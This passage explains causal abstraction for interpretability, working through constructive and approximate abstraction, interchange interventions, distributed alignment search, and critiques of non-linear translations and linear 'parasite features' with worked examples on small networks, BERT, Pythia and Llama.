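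For example, let X₁, X₂ and S be independent binary variables. If S = 0, then Y₁ = X₁ and Y₂ = X₂. If S = 1, then Y₁ = X₂ and Y₂ = X₁. The high-level model H has the same X₁ and X₂, with Z₁ = X₁ and Z₂ = X₂, and τ uses S to put the Y's back in order. Setting S alone matches doing nothing in H, because it leaves Z₁ and Z₂ unchanged. Setting S and Y₁ together matches setting one of the Z's. Setting Y₁ alone has no match, because which Z it would fix depends on S. Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart and all the predictions agree, so this is a strong abstraction. It is not constructive, because τ needs S to compute both Z₁ and Z₂.

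(The Y's must have no noise of their own. Otherwise, setting S would change which noise reaches which Z, and the models would agree only in distribution.)

Wentworth doubted that any other τ could make such an example constructive, but did not prove it. In the small version, no τ can. H's four variables form two pairs, and the variables in each pair always agree. A constructive τ would have to map four separate groups of L's five variables to these four variables. At least one pair would then come from two single variables in L, but no two variables in L always agree or always disagree. The conjecture is therefore false unless its technical conditions exclude cases like this one.

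### Approximate abstraction

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure how far a model falls short of a τ-abstraction. For each permitted low-level intervention and each noise setting, they compare the high-level state reached through L and τ with the one that H predicts. The error is the largest distance between the two, under the best choice of τ_U, and it is zero exactly when H is a τ-abstraction. The modeller chooses how to measure distance. A second version averages over the noise, and a third also averages over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Their example is heating a room to 70°F, which people don't do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. In the cholesterol case, suppose H predicts a risk of 90 whenever the total is 190. The diet that works through HDL gives 70, so the worst error is 20. If nine in ten diets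 work through LDL, the average error is 2. Beckers and colleagues keep the longest possible list of low-level interventions in their definition of constructive abstraction. They assume that every variable has finitely many values, which solves the problem with averages but not the one with the dropped mediator.

### Mapping upward and mapping downward

All of these definitions map low-level interventions to high-level ones. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull argue that most of the stricter notions should instead map high-level interventions to low-level ones. They describe a model by the queries it can answer. A query may be concrete, such as "what happens under do(X = 3)?", or abstract, such as "what happens if someone sets X?", which leaves the value open.

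Exact transformations map queries upward, and many low-level queries can map to the same high-level one. In the example with 99 voters, a group of 33 can cast 20 yes votes in more than 573 million ways, and setting the votes in any of these ways maps to setting the group's total to 20. Constructive abstraction, as Lorenz and Tull define it, maps queries downward, so the query about setting the group's total maps to a single low-level query about setting the 33 votes. Whatever votes are filled in, running L and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ to the votes and then running H. Lorenz and Tull prove that the upward map follows from the downward one once the values are filled in. The same holds for a version of abstraction that covers counterfactuals.

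Working downward also removes the difficulty with the chain. Queries about setting X or Y in H lead only to queries about setting X or Y in L, so the definition never tests do(Z = 0).

Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most common in practice. They thought the weaker notions would suit some applications better but left open which ones, and Lorenz and Tull report still no consensus on this. The applications differ in what people know about L. In climate science or neuroscience, L stands for a true mechanism that nobody can write down in full, whereas in a trained neural network every equation is known and anyone with access can set any variable.

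## Geiger et al.: when a neural network implements an algorithm

A neural network may solve a task perfectly without anyone knowing how, since a list of its weights does not show which steps lead from the question to the answer. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat the question of how the network works as a comparison between two causal models. L is the network, with one variable for each neuron, and H is an algorithm that someone thinks the network may be using.

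### What changes from 2017

The central condition is that of an exact transformation, without the probabilities:

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)) for every low-level intervention i in the domain of ω

Solve gives the states that satisfy all of a model's equations. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention that sets its input variables, so L and H have to agree on each input, much as Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformations require agreement for each noise setting.

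As before, ω must be surjective and preserve order. τ must now be surjective too, but both maps may be partial, so τ can be undefined for some states and ω for some interventions. A history that never settles is no longer a problem, because τ can be undefined for it. Leaving an intervention out of the domain of ω has the same effect as leaving it off a list of permitted interventions.

The largest change is to the interventions. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, whereas an interventional takes the variable's old equation and returns a new one, so the result can depend on what the variable would otherwise have been. One example in *Causal Abstraction* fixes a single digit of a number. If the interventional sets the tens digit to 0, a variable that would have been 274 becomes 204, and one that would have been 391 becomes 301. A hard intervention can't do this because it would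 set the variable to the same value in both cases.

Without restrictions, interventionals include every way of turning a model into another model with the same variables. *Causal Abstraction* therefore uses only sets of them, called intervention algebras, that satisfy two laws of hard interventions. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and intervening twice on the same variable gives the same result as performing only the second intervention. Setting digits satisfies both laws. Flipping a binary variable breaks the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value instead of giving the result of one flip.

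### Translation

Interventionals are needed because networks often spread a concept over several neurons, each of which also helps to encode other concepts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. The inputs X₁ and X₂ are 0 or 1, and two neurons mix them by a rotation of 20 degrees:

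N₁ = 0.94·X₁ − 0.34·X₂
N₂ = 0.34·X₁ + 0.94·X₂

The output is "true" if N₁ + N₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The candidate algorithm copies X₁ to V₁ and X₂ to V₂, and returns "true" if both are 1.

An interchange intervention can test whether N₁ plays the role of V₁. It runs a model on one input, the base, but sets part of the model to the value it would have had on another input, the source. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). In the algorithm, V₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the answer becomes "true". In the network, N₁ takes its source value of 0.60 while N₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network's answer stays "false" and N₁ fails the test.

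Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees gives new variables Y₁ and Y₂, which equal X₁ and X₂. Setting Y₁ to its source value of 1 and leaving Y₂ at 1 changes the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as in the algorithm. This intervention changes both N₁ and N₂ but preserves what they jointly encode about X₂.

The rotation is a translation, a one-to-one redescription of a model's states in new variables. *Causal Abstraction* proves that every translation is an exact transformation. Hard interventions on the new variables correspond to interventionals on the old ones, and these interventionals always form an intervention algebra.

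Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation in two steps. L implements H, relative to a class C of translations, if some translation in C turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. The second step is needed because exactness alone does not determine where L represents each high-level variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A constructive abstraction assigns each high-level variable its own group of translated variables.

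### The same/different network

Geiger, Harding and Icard work through a network that needs no translation. Its task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. Psychologists have used this task to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

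B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

The network has 13 variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is

U₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), U₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)
U₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄), U₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)

At most one unit in each row is above 0, so U₁ + U₂ is the distance d₁ = |X₁ − X₂|, and U₃ + U₄ is d₂ = |X₃ − X₄|. The remaining layers compute

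Output = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and an output of 0 means "same relation". With inputs of 0 or 1, the output is 0 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0.01 if only one does. (The minus sign before 0.99 is essential. With a plus, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 instead of 0.)

The state map sets B₁ to 1 if U₁ = U₂, B₂ to 1 if U₃ = U₄, and C to 1 if the output is 0. One test of B₁ uses the base input (0, 0, 1, 0), where only the first pair matches, and the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair does not. The interchange intervention copies B₁ from source to base in the algorithm, and copies U₁ and U₂ from source to base in the network.

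| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no intervention | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, so C = 0 | d₁ = 0, d₂ = 1, output 0.01 |
| After the intervention | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, so C = 1 | d₁ = 1, d₂ = 1, output 0 |

The answer changes from "different relation" to "same relation" at both levels.

If we keep the same base but set U₁ to 500, the state map still gives B₁ = 0 because U₁ and U₂ are unequal, and the algorithm still outputs "same relation". But d₁ is now 500 and d₂ is 1, so the network's output is 499 − 0.99 · 501 = 3.01, which means "different relation". The match fails whenever one distance is more than 199 times the other and neither is 0. It also fails if we set U₁ and U₂ both to 5. The state map treats this as a matching pair because the units are equal, while the rest of the network uses a distance of 10.

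Whether the algorithm is an abstraction of the network therefore depends on the domain of the maps. No input of 0s and 1s produces a 500 or two 5s. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to values that occur on some input or result from interchange interventions, and within that domain the algorithm matches the network perfectly. Beckers and Halpern require a state map that covers every state, so this map would not satisfy their definition.

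It would also rule out the abstraction for omitting the second hidden layer, a mediator like Z in the chain X → Z → Y. Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by counting only interventions on groups of neurons that belong to a high-level variable.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is a form of approximate abstraction, averaged over interventions and based only on final outputs. If the base and source inputs are identical in every intervention, it reduces to ordinary task accuracy.

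### A trained network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the same task, using random vectors as the objects, and it learned to answer perfectly. They looked for B₁ and B₂ inside it with distributed alignment search, which they introduced in the same paper. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts a rotation of one layer, so that interchange interventions on the rotated variables produce the answers the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher picks the algorithm first and then looks for it in the network.

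In the first layer, the best accuracies were:

| How they matched neurons to B₁ and B₂ | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best groups of neurons found by brute-force search | 0.60 |
| Groups of neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 |
| Learned rotation | 1.00 |

Guessing would give about 0.5. The search tried only sliding windows of neurons, and the second row shows that it missed some better groups. Still, no group tested came close to the rotation. The figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to find the rotation.

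Two checks suggested that the rotation had found real structure in the network. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object also solves the task, but no rotation raised its accuracy in the first layer above 0.52. In a small untrained network, rotations could not raise the accuracy at all, though they could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, which gave the search more random structure to exploit.

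A second experiment showed that a perfect score can be misleading. It used BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The search found a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00. A further rotation split this variable into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The variable had seemed to represent the relation between the two words, but it mostly represented which words they were. The same check on the same/different network found no such split.

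### Which translations to allow

Rotations are only a small class of translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard show what a more generous class lets in with a circuit that has the same inputs as the algorithm but different intermediate variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0
D₂ = the complete answer, computed directly from all four inputs
C = D₂

No part of this circuit compares A₃ with A₄ separately, and C does not depend on D₁. But defining B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂, gives a one-to-one re-description that turns the circuit into the two-step algorithm. If C includes this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm.

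Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on translations this happens almost everywhere. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, some translation makes the network implement the algorithm, under five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
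3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a translation recover the input from a layer's state, and so compute whatever variables the algorithm uses. Interchange interventions then combine parts of different states, mostly into combinations that no input produces. An unrestricted translation can send each combination to any state, and the third assumption guarantees that some state has the right output. Because the inputs are countable, the translation can send every combination to its own state with the right output.

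To test whether such translations could be found in practice, Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible network, a neural network whose input can be recovered from its output. On the trained same/different network, rotations worked well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in 2023. With a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the class of translations. On an untrained network, the most complex translations still reached more than 80% accuracy.

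They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet the reversible networks perfectly matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models do not satisfy its fifth assumption. For the largest model, an eight-layer reversible network gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

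Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this pattern favours rotations. Their dilemma is that restricting translations to linear ones assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, and some small networks do not, while lifting the restriction makes the result uninformative. Geiger, Harding and Icard answer that no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, though they do not treat this as a reason to restrict the definition.

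### Implementation without explanation

They accept the theorem instead. If a translation gives someone perfect control over a network in the algorithm's terms, they accept that the network implements the algorithm, however contrived the translation. The theorem reminds them of older arguments by the philosophers Putnam and Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They reply that a true claim of implementation need not explain much.

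Geiger et al. think a good explanation also predicts what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves the same/different task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the two-step algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed with arrows. This prediction is reasonable only if new objects lead to the right values of B₁ and B₂, which is unlikely if the translation has little to do with how the child's mind works. Geiger et al. cite work on language models in which variables found by linear translations helped predict behaviour on new versions of a task.

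One of Sutter, Minder and colleagues' own results supports this reply. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from those used to find the translation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues also describe the translation in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. But Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far when they write that reversible networks could not learn the required translations. The networks failed for the algorithm that copies the first object, where accuracy stayed near 50%, but their accuracy was often almost perfect for the other algorithms.

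### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder to rely on linear translations by showing that even these can link two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one variable. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman but affects nothing. To illustrate with invented numbers, let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let n be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on n.

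The variables g and n can be translated into u = g and v = n − g. This translation is linear, and it is one-to-one because g = u and n = u + v. For a sentence about one man, u = −1 and v = 0. An interchange intervention that copies u from a sentence about one woman sets u to 1 and leaves v at 0. Then n = u + v = 1, so the model writes "are". Gender now appears to control the verb, although only the translation links them.

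Their theorem gives conditions under which such a translation exists. There must be one direction in the network's states that separates two classes of input, like g, and another that controls the output, like n. The translation has to amplify the difference between the classes until it is large enough to change the output. This also amplifies differences within each class, so those must be small enough not to change the output by accident. If the classes lie at least 2δ apart, no state is further than m from 0 along the output direction, and the output is certain beyond a threshold of s, the condition is

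gap / spread > (m + s) / 2δ

where "gap" is the smallest distance from any state to a threshold and "spread" is the largest difference within a class. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the gender effect in a real model, Pythia with one billion parameters, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions. They then tested a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1, which has eight billion parameters and adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. An existing benchmark includes the hypothesis that models do this with a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a search using the slightly larger class of translations found one that worked on held-out problems.

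When they removed those two dimensions from the model's state, it still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with about 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions. This suggests that the model hardly needed the supposed carry variable to add. They caution that this is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one. The geometry also supported this conclusion. The direction that separated carries from non-carries was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas for noun-verb agreement the corresponding directions could line up.

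We can easily rule out the gender rule by checking its predictions, because the model does not write "are" after "the woman". It is harder to check for a carry variable this way, because every correct method of addition predicts the same sums, whether or not it carries the one.
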